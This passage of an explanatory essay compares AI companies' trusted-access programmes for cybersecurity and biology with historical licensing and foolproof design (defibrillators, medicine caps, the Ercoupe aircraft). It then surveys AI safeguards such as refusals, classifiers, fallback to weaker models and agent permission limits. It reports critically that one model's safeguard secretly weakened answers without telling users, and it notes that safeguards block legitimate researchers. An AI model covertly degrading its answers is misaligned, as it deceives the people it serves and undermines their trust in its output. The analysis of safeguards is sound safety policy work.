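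Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity restrictions, so a verified tester who asks about biology gets the same treatment as the public. It covers work on the organisation's own systems, and anyone who wants to do this work for clients must apply separately. Some uses remain banned in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage, the mass destruction of data, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. Anthropic also bans any request with a stated malicious intent, but few serious criminals will disclose their intent.

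Members must generally let Anthropic store their prompts and the model's responses, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. Automated systems flag suspicious activity for people to review. Some organisations that already had an exemption from storage can keep it, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data on infrastructure they control.

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants keep ordinary service and can reapply after seven days. Some could do little to improve their chances, because an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed grounds for caution including an organisation's legal environment, the risk that somebody could compel it to share access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies.

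### OpenAI and the promise of objective criteria

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promises to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and aims to automate the decisions over time. It says that deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" is neither practical nor appropriate. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

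OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what a verified user gained, using the example of a request for working code to exploit a published flaw in a common web-programming library. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With verified access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more closely vetted users, went ahead, built the attack and tried it on a test service. A website's address does not show whether the user has permission to attack it, so the safety of that last answer depended on OpenAI's earlier check of the user.

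OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier and a more permissive Red one. Individuals over 18 can apply only for Blue, while organisations can apply for Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity model, requires a further approval. The criteria include identity and intended use, which an applicant can document, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of opinion. Whatever the programme's founders intended, judging applicants on that ability means picking winners to some degree.

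OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly swapped positions on access for independent researchers since April. Blue approval does not change the restrictions on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so independent researchers face the same restrictions on them as the general public. Anthropic's lowest tier offers these researchers the company's newest Mythos model for defensive work.

### Biology

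The biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form is for organisations only. Whoever fills it in must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms call for a named person to watch for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and pay certain third-party claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, again at its "sole discretion".

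GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, has a separate check. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI first offered the model to qualified business customers in the United States and extended access in September to eligible organisations worldwide. These organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

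Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The company had enrolled the first participants by the time it launched Mythos 5.1, and researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

An institution vouches for its scientists somewhat as a doctor vouches for a patient by writing a prescription. This helps when the wording of a request does not reveal its purpose. Requiring this backing also excludes competent biologists without an employer from OpenAI's programmes.

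### How these compare with a public licence

These programmes are closer to the European permits for explosive ingredients, which depend on identity and purpose, than to a pilot's certificate, because none of them centres on a test of skill. They also follow the Time essay in qualifying whole organisations and then limiting how many people in each may use the dangerous functions.

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own standards and can change them, whereas only Congress could change the standard it wrote for steamboat engineers. This flexibility helps when the technology changes every few months. In early October, for instance, Anthropic was not accepting applications from firms that wanted to build security products on its relaxed models, but it has since opened a route for some defensive products. However, applicants have no legal right to access, even if they meet every published requirement.

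A steamboat engineer could appeal against a refusal, but an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply to the company. Banned users can fill in a form, which Anthropic's own safeguards team reads. No outside body hears either case, although the US government helps to review applications for the top security tier.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a register of approved users. Their published rules don't describe any exchange of rejected applicants' names like the one between customs officers in the 1850s, and a person whom Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI the same day.

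AI companies can check every request and cut off access at once, which no licensing board has ever been able to do. A flight examiner, for example, watches a pilot for an hour or two and may never see him again. This power makes up for much of the main weakness of purpose licences, which is that they give no view of what happens after the sale. But stored conversations do not show whether a tester had the system owner's permission, or where an exploit went after the tester copied it.

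### Identity checks on everyone else

Ordinary users have also started to face identity checks. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that some consumers might have to show government identification. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked for it when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. They must show the physical original, and Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards or digital licences. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

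Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* restricts the consumer product to adults and lets the company disable an account that shows signs of belonging to a minor. The user can recover the account by passing an age check run by another outside company, Yoti, which offers to estimate age from a selfie without any document. Anthropic learns only whether the user passed.

These identity checks help the company trace someone who causes harm and make it harder for a banned user to return with a new email address, but they do not measure competence or purpose.

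Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls on governments to require wider "Know Your Customer" measures, a term from banking, where banks must by law find out who their customers are. Providers would identify anyone obtaining very large amounts of computing power or elevated access to high-risk capabilities, find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for signs of evasion or serious misuse. Countries would agree on a common minimum, with rules for keeping records and sharing information securely, so that malicious customers could not exploit those with the weakest checks.

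This would supply a shared standard and some way for one provider to learn from another, both of which the company programmes lack. It also would not affect most people, since few rent a data centre or need to write exploits. Microsoft would benefit commercially, because it is a large seller of computing power and can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small rival. The history of licensing gives good reason to watch for that when governments write the rules, but not to reject the idea.

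### Legitimate users who cannot get in

The most immediate objection to restrictions is that they hurt people who would use these tools well. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a hospital in Kenya that needed it had to wait.

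Small operators have particular trouble getting access. A freelance tester cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual, even if she holds every certificate on the company's list. If she registers a firm, it must either provide proof such as a recent credit for finding a flaw, or have existed for a year and have at least two certified testers. A large bank with a mediocre red team may find the process easier.

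The companies reply that most defensive work needs no verification. Anyone can ask the public models to review code or fix a known flaw. Anthropic also gives some customers indirect access to a restricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. Since August, business customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos scan their software and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot use the scanner to ask for an exploit.

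That is a good answer for companies that want their software fixed, and such companies far outnumber professional attackers. It does little for the freelancer, whose job is to attack. It may also work poorly in biology, where the same laboratory instructions can be both useful and dangerous.

### Stored identity data

Every identity check creates data worth stealing, and Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, gives two recent cases. Hackers breached a contractor of the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 identity documents that users had submitted to appeal automated guesses that they were under age. In September 2026 a criminal service offered 153 million scans of US and Canadian driving licences. Reports traced them to IDScan.net, a company that mostly checks identification in person and in shops, and it acknowledged that an intruder may have copied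 customer information. Kolas adds that AI, the technology prompting the checks, is also making such thefts easier.

Anthropic says it does not copy or store the images, asks for the minimum, and never trains models on them. Keeping the images at Persona protects them from a break-in at Anthropic, but the Discord documents leaked from a contractor. Deleting the images is safer, and Yoti deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the user's age.

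Licensing makes it harder to delete users' identity data than a one-time age check does. Once a user's age is confirmed, no record of who they are is needed. But a company that wants to withdraw someone's access and keep them out needs some lasting record of that person, or they could return with the same passport. This seems a strong reason to limit full identity checks to high-risk access, where fewer people's data would need protecting and knowing who the users are is more useful.

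Stored conversations are also a risk because a security team's questions to the model may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in its systems. A thief could use that information faster than a stolen passport. Anthropic's plan to leave such data on the customer's own infrastructure would help, but until it is ready, most members have to trust the company to keep the data safe.

### Models that no licence reaches

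All these checks depend on an account that a company can refuse or close. People can run an open-weight model without an account, and changing the rules later does not remove the copies they have already downloaded. If such a model can do what Mythos does, a criminal has no reason to apply to Anthropic, so the licence restricts only people who are willing to apply.

Anthropic does not dispute this. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. It argues that restricting access gives defenders time to repair flaws before similar models become generally available or reach attackers. At least one rival has since come close. In Anthropic's November comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored about the same as Mythos 5.1 on a cybersecurity test, although each company used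 its own tasks. OpenAI has also chosen to restrict its model, but that does not commit other companies to do the same.

Checks on users can also lengthen the head start by making distillation harder. In distillation, a rival copies a strong model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic, and these would be harder to open if each one needed a real passport. Anthropic also says that the copied abilities can lack adequate safeguards.

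The benefit of the extra months depends on what defenders do with them. Anthropic reported in June that confirming flaws, telling the software's maintainers and getting repairs written and installed now took longer than finding the flaws. If a flaw that Mythos found in May is still unfixed the following spring, an unlicensed model could find it too.

Biological threats are harder to fix than software flaws, because new vaccines and treatments take far longer to produce than a software update. A licence may therefore work better at a later stage, when a biological design is turned into a physical thing. Microsoft's proposals include stronger screening of customers and genetic sequences. A company that makes DNA to order can check who is buying and what the sequence does, even if the customer designed it with a model that has no safeguards.

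## Designing a machine that an untrained person can use safely

Licensing restricts who may use a dangerous machine without making the machine safer. The alternative is foolproof design, which prevents a harmful action, removes the harm from it, or makes it hard to do by mistake, whoever the user is. For example, a microwave oven could burn anyone who ran it with the door open, so manufacturers put switches in the door latch that stop the oven when the door opens. People can therefore use it safely without training.

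### Why design can beat training

Trained people still get tired, forget things and improvise when the proper procedure is slow. A pharmacist at the end of a long shift may not remember the warnings about daily methotrexate. Software that rejects a daily dose without a cancer diagnosis works even if the pharmacist has forgotten the warnings or never read them.

Users have to be trained one by one, and retrained when their skills fade, but a safety feature built into the machine applies to everyone who uses it, including people who skipped the training. The "doctor pump" on steamboats, for example, supplied the boiler with water whether the engineer was drunk or sober.

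Some users cannot be trained because nobody knows in advance who they will be. For example, a commuter may find a stranger in cardiac arrest on a station platform. Unless the commuter can use a defibrillator immediately, the stranger may get no help until an ambulance comes.

Safety built into a machine's design protects every user, so a fault in the design affects all of them. Design also covers only the situations its designers thought of, whereas an engineer running an engine can notice a strange noise and stop it. The case for relying on design is therefore strongest where designers already know the danger well.

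### Remove, guard, then instruct

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. They first try to remove the hazard. If they cannot, they put a guard between the hazard and people, and they rely on instructions only for the danger that remains. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health teaches a five-level version that adds replacing the hazard with something milder and, at the bottom, protective equipment such as gloves.

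The looped cord of an old-fashioned window blind can strangle a toddler. A cordless blind removes the hazard. A bracket that holds the cord tight against the wall guards against it, but only if someone has screwed the bracket in. A warning label works only if a parent reads it and then remembers to tie up the cord every evening for years. The measures rank in this order because each depends more than the last on people doing the right thing. A manufacturer may still prefer the label because it costs almost nothing.

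Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer, applied the same thinking to factory mistakes. His book *Zero Quality Control* (1986) describes a plant where workers assembled a small switch that needed two springs. They sometimes left one out, and telling them to be more careful helped only for a while. Shingo had each worker begin by putting two springs on a small dish. If a spring was still on the dish at the end, the worker could see the mistake before the switch left the bench. He called such methods *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing. He had earlier used a word meaning fool-proofing, but dropped it after it upset a worker.

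A pillbox with a compartment for each day is a household example of a design that makes mistakes visible in time to correct them, without improving the user's memory. A full compartment on Tuesday night means that the owner missed Tuesday's pill, and an empty one keeps him from taking it twice.

Some devices physically prevent the next step. Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, calls them forcing functions in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988). One example is a microwave's door switch, an interlock that blocks a dangerous step until a safe condition is met. Another is a gate at the top of the stairs, which a small child cannot get past until an adult opens it.

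Norman also warned that people disable forcing functions that annoy them. Most new American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had buckled their belts. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Drivers buckled the belts permanently behind them or had the system disconnected, and by the end of 1974 Congress had barred regulators from requiring it.

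### A defibrillator for anyone

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping, and the person collapses within seconds. An electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return. The chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with each minute without treatment, so an ambulance often arrives too late. But a shock can also disrupt a heart that is beating normally, which is why hospitals and ambulance services once let only trained staff use defibrillators.

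The automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall in airports and sports halls, makes most of the decisions that used to require trained staff.

| Decision | Manual defibrillator | Automated defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Has the heart stopped pumping? | Operator examines the patient | User checks whether the person responds and breathes normally |
| Where do the electrodes go? | Operator knows | Pictures on the pads show the places |
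| Are they making good contact? | Operator checks | Device measures the electrical resistance between the pads |
| Would a shock help? | Operator reads the heart trace | Device analyses the trace |
| How strong should it be? | Operator sets the energy | Device uses a preset level |
| Is anyone touching the patient? | Operator looks and calls a warning | Device gives a spoken warning; user looks |
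| What next? | Operator decides | Device prompts chest compressions, then checks the rhythm again |
| Will the machine work when someone needs it? | Staff test it | Device tests itself and displays the result |

The defibrillator's most important safety feature is an interlock that disables the shock button unless the device has detected a rhythm that a shock can treat. A user who mistakes a faint for a cardiac arrest will therefore almost certainly do no harm with it. In 1997 an American Heart Association task force recommended that the devices recognise at least 90% of clear cases of fibrillation and withhold the shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms, with the stricter standard applying to the error that would hurt a healthy person.

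*Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator* (Gundry and colleagues, 1999) tested how much skill the device still requires of its user. The study timed 15 untrained children and 22 emergency medical technicians and paramedics in a mock cardiac arrest on a mannequin. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver the shock, compared with 67 for the professionals. The slowest child took 111 seconds, and the slowest professional took 87. Every child put the pads in acceptable places and kept clear during the shock.

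Twenty-three seconds is short compared with the wait for a professional to arrive. However, the experiment used a mannequin, so it could not show how a frightened bystander behaves, and it measured speed rather than survival.

*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004) describes a large trial that measured survival. The researchers recruited some 19,000 volunteers at 993 places in North America, such as shopping malls and apartment complexes. They randomly assigned each place to train its volunteers either in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) alone or in CPR and the use of a defibrillator kept on site. At the places with defibrillators, 30 of the 128 people whose hearts stopped (23%) lived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 (14%) at the others. Nobody received an inappropriate shock.

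All of those volunteers had taken a course, so the trial supports the device only for people with brief training. Evidence on complete beginners comes from Chicago's airports, which put defibrillators where any passenger could reach them. Caffrey, Willoughby and colleagues (2002), in *Public Use of Automated External Defibrillators*, counted 18 people there with ventricular fibrillation over two years. Rescuers revived 11 of them, and in six of those cases the rescuer had never trained with the device or used one. Three of those six rescuers had medical degrees, though, so very few were true laypeople.

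The designers left the user to recognise the emergency, fetch the defibrillator and do chest compressions, and these steps are now the weak points. Most cardiac arrests happen at home, where there is seldom a defibrillator nearby, and very few of the trial's survivors were in apartment complexes. CPR training still helps, because a wall-mounted defibrillator cannot do chest compressions.

### Caps that keep children out

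The cap on a medicine bottle must be easy for adults to open and hard for toddlers. American law has required child-resistant packaging for most oral prescription drugs since 1974. The packaging is tested on children aged about three and a half to just over four. Each child gets five minutes to try to open the package, watches an adult open it, then gets five more minutes, with permission to use their teeth. The package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it before the demonstration, at least 80% fail overall, and at least 90% of a panel of older adults can open it and close it again.

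A package can therefore be legal even if up to a fifth of the children open it. Even so, in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, Rodgers (1996) estimated that the caps had cut the death rate from these drugs among children under five by up to 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. He compared actual deaths with the number expected without the caps, allowing for the long-term fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people took.

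An earlier study by the economist Kip Viscusi, *The Lulling Effect* (1984), was less encouraging. He found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to the caps, and a rise in poisonings from other painkillers. He suggested that parents trusted the caps too much and put bottles within children's reach. Some parents also found the caps so awkward that they left them off. The share of poisonings from bottles left open rose from 41% in 1972 to 49% in 1978.

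Both studies could be right if parents did become somewhat more careless but the caps still kept many children from swallowing a fatal amount. Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which are not fatal, in the first years of the rule, while Rodgers counted deaths over a much longer period. Viscusi's evidence of bottles left open also supports the current test's requirement that older adults be able to use the cap, since a cap gives no protection if people with arthritis cannot close it.

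### A questionnaire instead of a doctor

A cap keeps the wrong person away from a medicine. It is harder to decide whether a medicine suits the person who wants it, and doctors normally make that decision. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a rule that lets a drug company build part of that decision into the sale.

Until then, a company could sell a drug without a prescription only if the label alone gave people enough information to choose and use it correctly. In 2023 FDA approved the daily contraceptive pill Opill and the nasal spray Narcan, which reverses opioid overdoses, for sale on this basis. Narcan is near the top of the hierarchy of controls because its active ingredient has almost no effect on someone who has taken no opioids. A bystander who gives it to someone who collapsed for another reason is unlikely to harm them.

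Other drugs require a judgment too complex to explain on a label. Under the rule, the company may propose an extra step that the buyer has to complete. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) illustrates this with an imaginary "Drug X". The buyer answers questions about himself on the company's secure website, as he would for a doctor, and a program works out his risk of a serious side effect so that he doesn't have to judge it himself. People whose risk is too high cannot buy the drug.

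Many commenters also wanted a pharmacist to check that the drug was suitable and that the buyer had really completed the step. FDA rejected this, reasoning that requiring a consultation that was not necessary for safety would only make the drug harder to get. The agency's main estimate is that skipping the visit to a doctor would save a buyer $33.62 per purchase, with a range from $0 to $67.23. The company must report failures of the extra step to FDA, taking over one of the operator's old jobs, which was to report faults to someone who could fix them.

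The most likely first candidate is rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug that AstraZeneca sells as Crestor. Earlier attempts to sell such drugs without a prescription raised FDA concerns that the wrong people would take them, according to GoodRx, a company that publishes drug information. AstraZeneca paid for a study of a web application in which users enter details such as their age and medical history and receive one of three answers: "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use".

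*A Technology-Assisted Web Application for Consumer Access to a Nonprescription Statin Medication* (Nissen and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,196 participants for six months. They entered their cholesterol values, blood pressure and other medicines themselves. The first self-assessment agreed with a clinician's for 90.7% of them, so about one person in eleven got a first result that a clinician would not have given. For use of the drug over the whole study, the agreement was 98.1%. Participants' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 35.5%. The study had no comparison group that saw a doctor or read an ordinary label, so it does not show how much of this success was due to the application.

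AstraZeneca would have to fill that gap. A company must show that a conventional label fails before it can win approval for an extra step, according to Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step*. A freeze on new regulations pushed the rule's effective date from January to May 2025 (Livornese, 2025, *No ACNU Yet; Effective Date Delayed Again*). As of July 2026, FDA had approved no drug with an added condition.

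In both the questionnaire and the defibrillator, a program makes the expert's decision. But the defibrillator takes its readings directly from the patient's heart, so a user can't get a shock delivered by giving false information, while the web application relies on what people type. A man who gets "Do not use" can go back and change his answers about his medical history. Few people have a reason to do that for a cholesterol drug, and those who do mostly endanger themselves, but many would do it for a drug that people take for pleasure or resell. One commenter asked FDA to limit the scheme to drugs with a low risk of misuse. The agency declined and said it would consider that risk in each application.

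### The aircraft that would not spin

In the 1930s, stalls killed many private pilots. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and abruptly loses lift. If one wing stalls before the other, the aircraft can drop into a spin, and near the ground the pilot has no room to recover. Instructors taught pilots to avoid stalls, but Fred Weick, an American government engineer, set out to design an aircraft that made this training unnecessary.

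Weick (1941), in *Development of the ERCOUPE … An Airplane for Simplified Private Flying*, described a two-seater that would be simple, quick to learn and free of the difficulties of stalling and spinning. He limited how far the pilot could raise the elevator, the surface on the tail that tilts the nose up, so that the wings could not reach the stalling angle in normal flight. He also connected the rudders to the ailerons, the surfaces that bank the aircraft, so that one wheel worked both. The aircraft needed no rudder pedals, and the pilot could not set the rudders against the ailerons in the way that starts a spin.

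The Ercoupe's simplified controls were exemplary by the hierarchy of controls. Plane & Pilot's *The Ercoupe* recounts that the government responded by creating a special certificate for people who had never used rudder pedals. It allowed them to fly only aircraft with simplified controls, and the Ercoupe was then the only one. The manufacturer aimed the aircraft at non-professional pilots, and according to *ERCO Ercoupe*, Macy's department store sold it in the men's department. The factory built more than 4,000 in 1946.

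The aviation writer Richard Collins reports the Ercoupe's safety record in Air Facts' *Carnage in the beginning…*, using figures from a 1952 study by the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated accidents. The Ercoupe had 10.4 fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours, the worst rate of any two-seater. The Cessna 120/140, a conventional aircraft with pedals, had the best, at 3.0. The average for private flying was about 4.8.

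Collins blames human nature, saying that pilots believed the aircraft was safe and flew it accordingly. He calls the certificate with less training "a sad and tragic mistake". Psychologists call this behavior risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks, which offsets some of the protection. The explanation is reasonable, but the crash rate alone cannot establish it, because the Ercoupe differed in at least three other ways.

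The Ercoupe's design replaced a familiar danger with a less familiar one. An Ercoupe that gets too slow stays under control but sinks fast. *Easy Flyer*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes "a lot of steep descents to impact" in the Ercoupe's accident history. With the wheel all the way back, the pilot cannot raise the nose to soften the landing without adding a lot of power. The instruction manual even suggested losing height by rocking the wings from side to side, if necessary with the wheel held fully back.

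Aviation Consumer's *Ercoupe/Cadet* reviewed the 100 most recent Ercoupe accidents and found seven losses of control in flight. Only one looked like a stall, and the other six involved very high sink rates. Weick had overcome the hazard he set out to address, but limiting the elevator cannot prevent some other kinds of accident. Six pilots ran out of usable fuel while the gauge in front of them showed the level falling, and seven hit obstacles after take-off.

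The Ercoupe also had different pilots from aircraft that required full training, because it was sold in a department store and some buyers took a shortened course. Aviation Consumer suspects that aircraft with a safe reputation attract pilots who let their skills lapse and expect the design to protect them. In one accident, the owner had let a father and son with no flying experience take the aircraft up because it was easy to fly. They reached 250 feet before they lost control. Neglected engines caused another 26 of the 100 accidents. Some of those engines had fifty-year-old parts, but parts that old cannot explain the 1952 figure, when most Ercoupes were about six years old.

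The third difficulty is that the rate itself is uncertain. It depends on the number of hours flown, and Flying magazine notes that nobody accurately tallies private flying by type of aircraft. If Ercoupe owners flew twice as much as the board assumed, the true rate was 5.2, close to the average. Collins's article does not give the number of crashes behind each rate, so a few accidents more or less may change the rates a good deal. It also reports a rate of 8.7 for the Taylorcraft, an ordinary two-seater with no special safety features. Collins had taught in both the Taylorcraft and the Cessna and could not explain why the Taylorcraft's rate was almost three times as high. A gap of that size can evidently arise without a revolutionary design or a special certificate.

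The Ercoupe's safety record looks better in later figures, but still not good. Ercoupe owners arguing by email in 2009 quoted a 1979 comparison of 33 aircraft types, in which the Ercoupe had the seventh-worst overall accident rate and the worst rate for landing short of the runway. It had fewer stall accidents than the Cessna 150, a popular trainer. One of the owners, William Bayne, blamed poor maintenance and poor flying, and pointed out that instructors supervised much of the Cessna's flying. He also described a Mrs. Freed, who had never had a lesson and took off by accident when she opened the throttle instead of closing it. She landed the aircraft with minor damage.

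Government research from the same decade supports the general point about pilots. Shrager (1975), in *Analysis of Selected General Aviation Stall/Spin Accidents*, found that only one aircraft type stood out as more prone to stall/spin accidents after controlling for pilot experience and how the aircraft were used. Raw comparisons between types therefore partly reflect differences in who flies them and how.

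The evidence shows that removing a leading cause of death did not give the Ercoupe a better overall safety record than its rivals, though it does not prove that the design made flying more dangerous. According to an owner who interviewed him, Weick said he had misjudged how much safety depended on the pilot's judgment rather than on the aircraft.

The pattern returned half a century later with the Cirrus, a light aircraft that carries a parachute for the whole airframe. At first its accident rate was far worse than that of comparable aircraft, which Collins again attributed to its pilots. The record improved after the manufacturer and the owners' association pressed for better training, which, Air Facts explains, included teaching pilots to use the parachute more readily. The parachute can't save anyone while the pilot is still trying to salvage the landing, so pilots needed training before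 it could do much good.

### What the successes have in common

The defibrillator has one purpose, so its makers could leave out every control that was not needed to restart a heart. Ercoupe owners, however, could fly wherever they liked. Weick could design the plane not to spin, but owners still decided what weather to fly in, which runway to use, how much to load and when to turn back. The PAVE checklist is meant to teach pilots how to make these decisions.

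A device with one purpose can also offer very few actions. A defibrillator user can switch it on, stick down two pads and press a button, so its engineers could work through nearly every order in which a confused person might do those things. The designers of a bottle cap had even fewer actions to consider.

These designers also knew the hazard in advance. Doctors had studied fibrillation for decades, so engineers could test their software on recorded heartbeats before anyone's life depended on it. Regulators could give a child-resistant cap to two hundred children and count how many opened it. Weick knew about the stall, but the high sink rate partly resulted from his own solution, and a designer can't learn from past accidents with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

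Finally, these designs depend on the user meaning well, or at least having no plan. The rescuer wants the patient to live, and the toddler is only curious, but an adult who wants to poison someone can open a child-resistant bottle in two seconds. When a safety measure has to hold against the user, someone must come back to check it, as with the safety valve that inspectors could lock away from a steamboat's crew. The drivers who defeated their seat belts in 1974 meant no harm, and a person determined to get past an obstacle will try harder than they did.

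The statin questionnaire meets the first three conditions and depends heavily on the fourth. A general-purpose AI system meets none of them fully. People use it for almost anything and can type whatever they like, some of its dangers become known only after release, and a few of its users intend harm. Its filters therefore have to handle problems that do not arise with the bottle cap or the defibrillator.

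## Built-in safeguards in AI systems open to everyone

An AI company can train safeguards into the model, add checks on its inputs and outputs, or limit what it can do in the outside world. Those limits work like the interlocks familiar to safety engineers. The other two kinds of safeguard depend on judging what someone means by a sentence, unlike mechanical safeguards such as boiler valves and bottle caps.

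### Refusals

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent has usually learned to do so in training. The developer writes a policy on which requests to refuse, trains the model on many examples, and rewards answers that follow the policy. The model then tends to refuse similar requests, including ones worded in ways nobody anticipated.

Refusals mainly address misuse, but the same training can reduce error. For example, a model can decline to confirm a daily dose of methotrexate and ask whether the doctor meant weekly. Unlike a microwave's door switch, which can only stop the oven or let it run, a model can also refuse part of a request and help with the rest. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did this when it would not write an exploit but offered a tool for finding vulnerable software.

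A safeguard that relies on a model's judgment is less dependable than an automatic lockout. A defibrillator disables its shock button when it detects no shockable rhythm, whatever the rescuer believes, but a model that weighs each request will sometimes misjudge one.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program that reads the conversation and can block it. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, which its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a task in a restricted area or when the model produces something harmful. Because the filter is separate, it can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give.

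To build a safety classifier, the developer writes rules that distinguish allowed content from restricted content, creates training examples from the rules, trains the classifier on them, and tests how often it blocks harmless content (a false positive) or lets harmful content through (a false negative). Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives by leaving a safety margin around the dangerous material, so its filter also blocks some requests that are very likely benign.

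Filters address misuse but do almost nothing about ordinary error, since a wrong tax calculation looks as harmless as a right one. They can also inconvenience people who asked for nothing unusual. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

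### Switching to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer many of the requests its filters blocked. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the skills that make Fable useful in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry could also help someone build a cyberattack or a dangerous weapon.

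If a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the system runs it on an older model and shows the user a notice. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 now handles flagged requests about biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 still handles those about attacking computer systems. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Opus also has its own safeguards and may refuse the request.

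In the hierarchy of controls, this amounts to replacing a hazard with something milder. It addresses misuse without relying on the weaker model's judgment, because that model can provide less information useful for causing harm. It does not prevent error and may add a little, since a weaker model will probably make more mistakes on a hard biology question. The notice at least informs the user of the change.

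One of Fable 5's original safeguards weakened the model's answers to requests about building advanced AI models without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours of the release. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that recent models can speed up their own development and that the restriction would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. By June 11 Anthropic had apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed that but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

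The critics were right about the secrecy. A hidden safeguard of this kind prevents misuse by causing errors, including for people the filter flags by mistake. A pharmacist who suspects a forged prescription can refuse to fill it, but should not secretly hand over sugar pills instead.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent can send email, buy things or run code, so misreading an instruction can do more than produce a wrong sentence. Even a small mistake may alter data, change who has access to an account, or start a process that nobody can stop. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "action amplification" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026), a perspective piece with no new experiments. They mainly recommend ordinary safety engineering, in which the model should only propose actions and a program outside it should decide whether to authorise them.

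Kasneci and Kasneci propose sorting actions by risk. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically. Medium-risk ones would need explicit confirmation from a person, which helps only if that person really checks. High-risk ones would need independent verification. If the program could not tell where an instruction came from, it would block the action.

Permission limits address both error and misuse. An agent that can read a calendar but has no access to the bank account cannot empty the account, even if it misunderstands its owner or a criminal manipulates it. Microsoft proposes that every agent should have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose, and permissions that cover only its task. But someone has to set those permissions, and users annoyed by repeated requests for access may grant everything at the start. The limits also can't prevent harm within the task, since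 an agent with permission to send email can send cruel or fraudulent messages.

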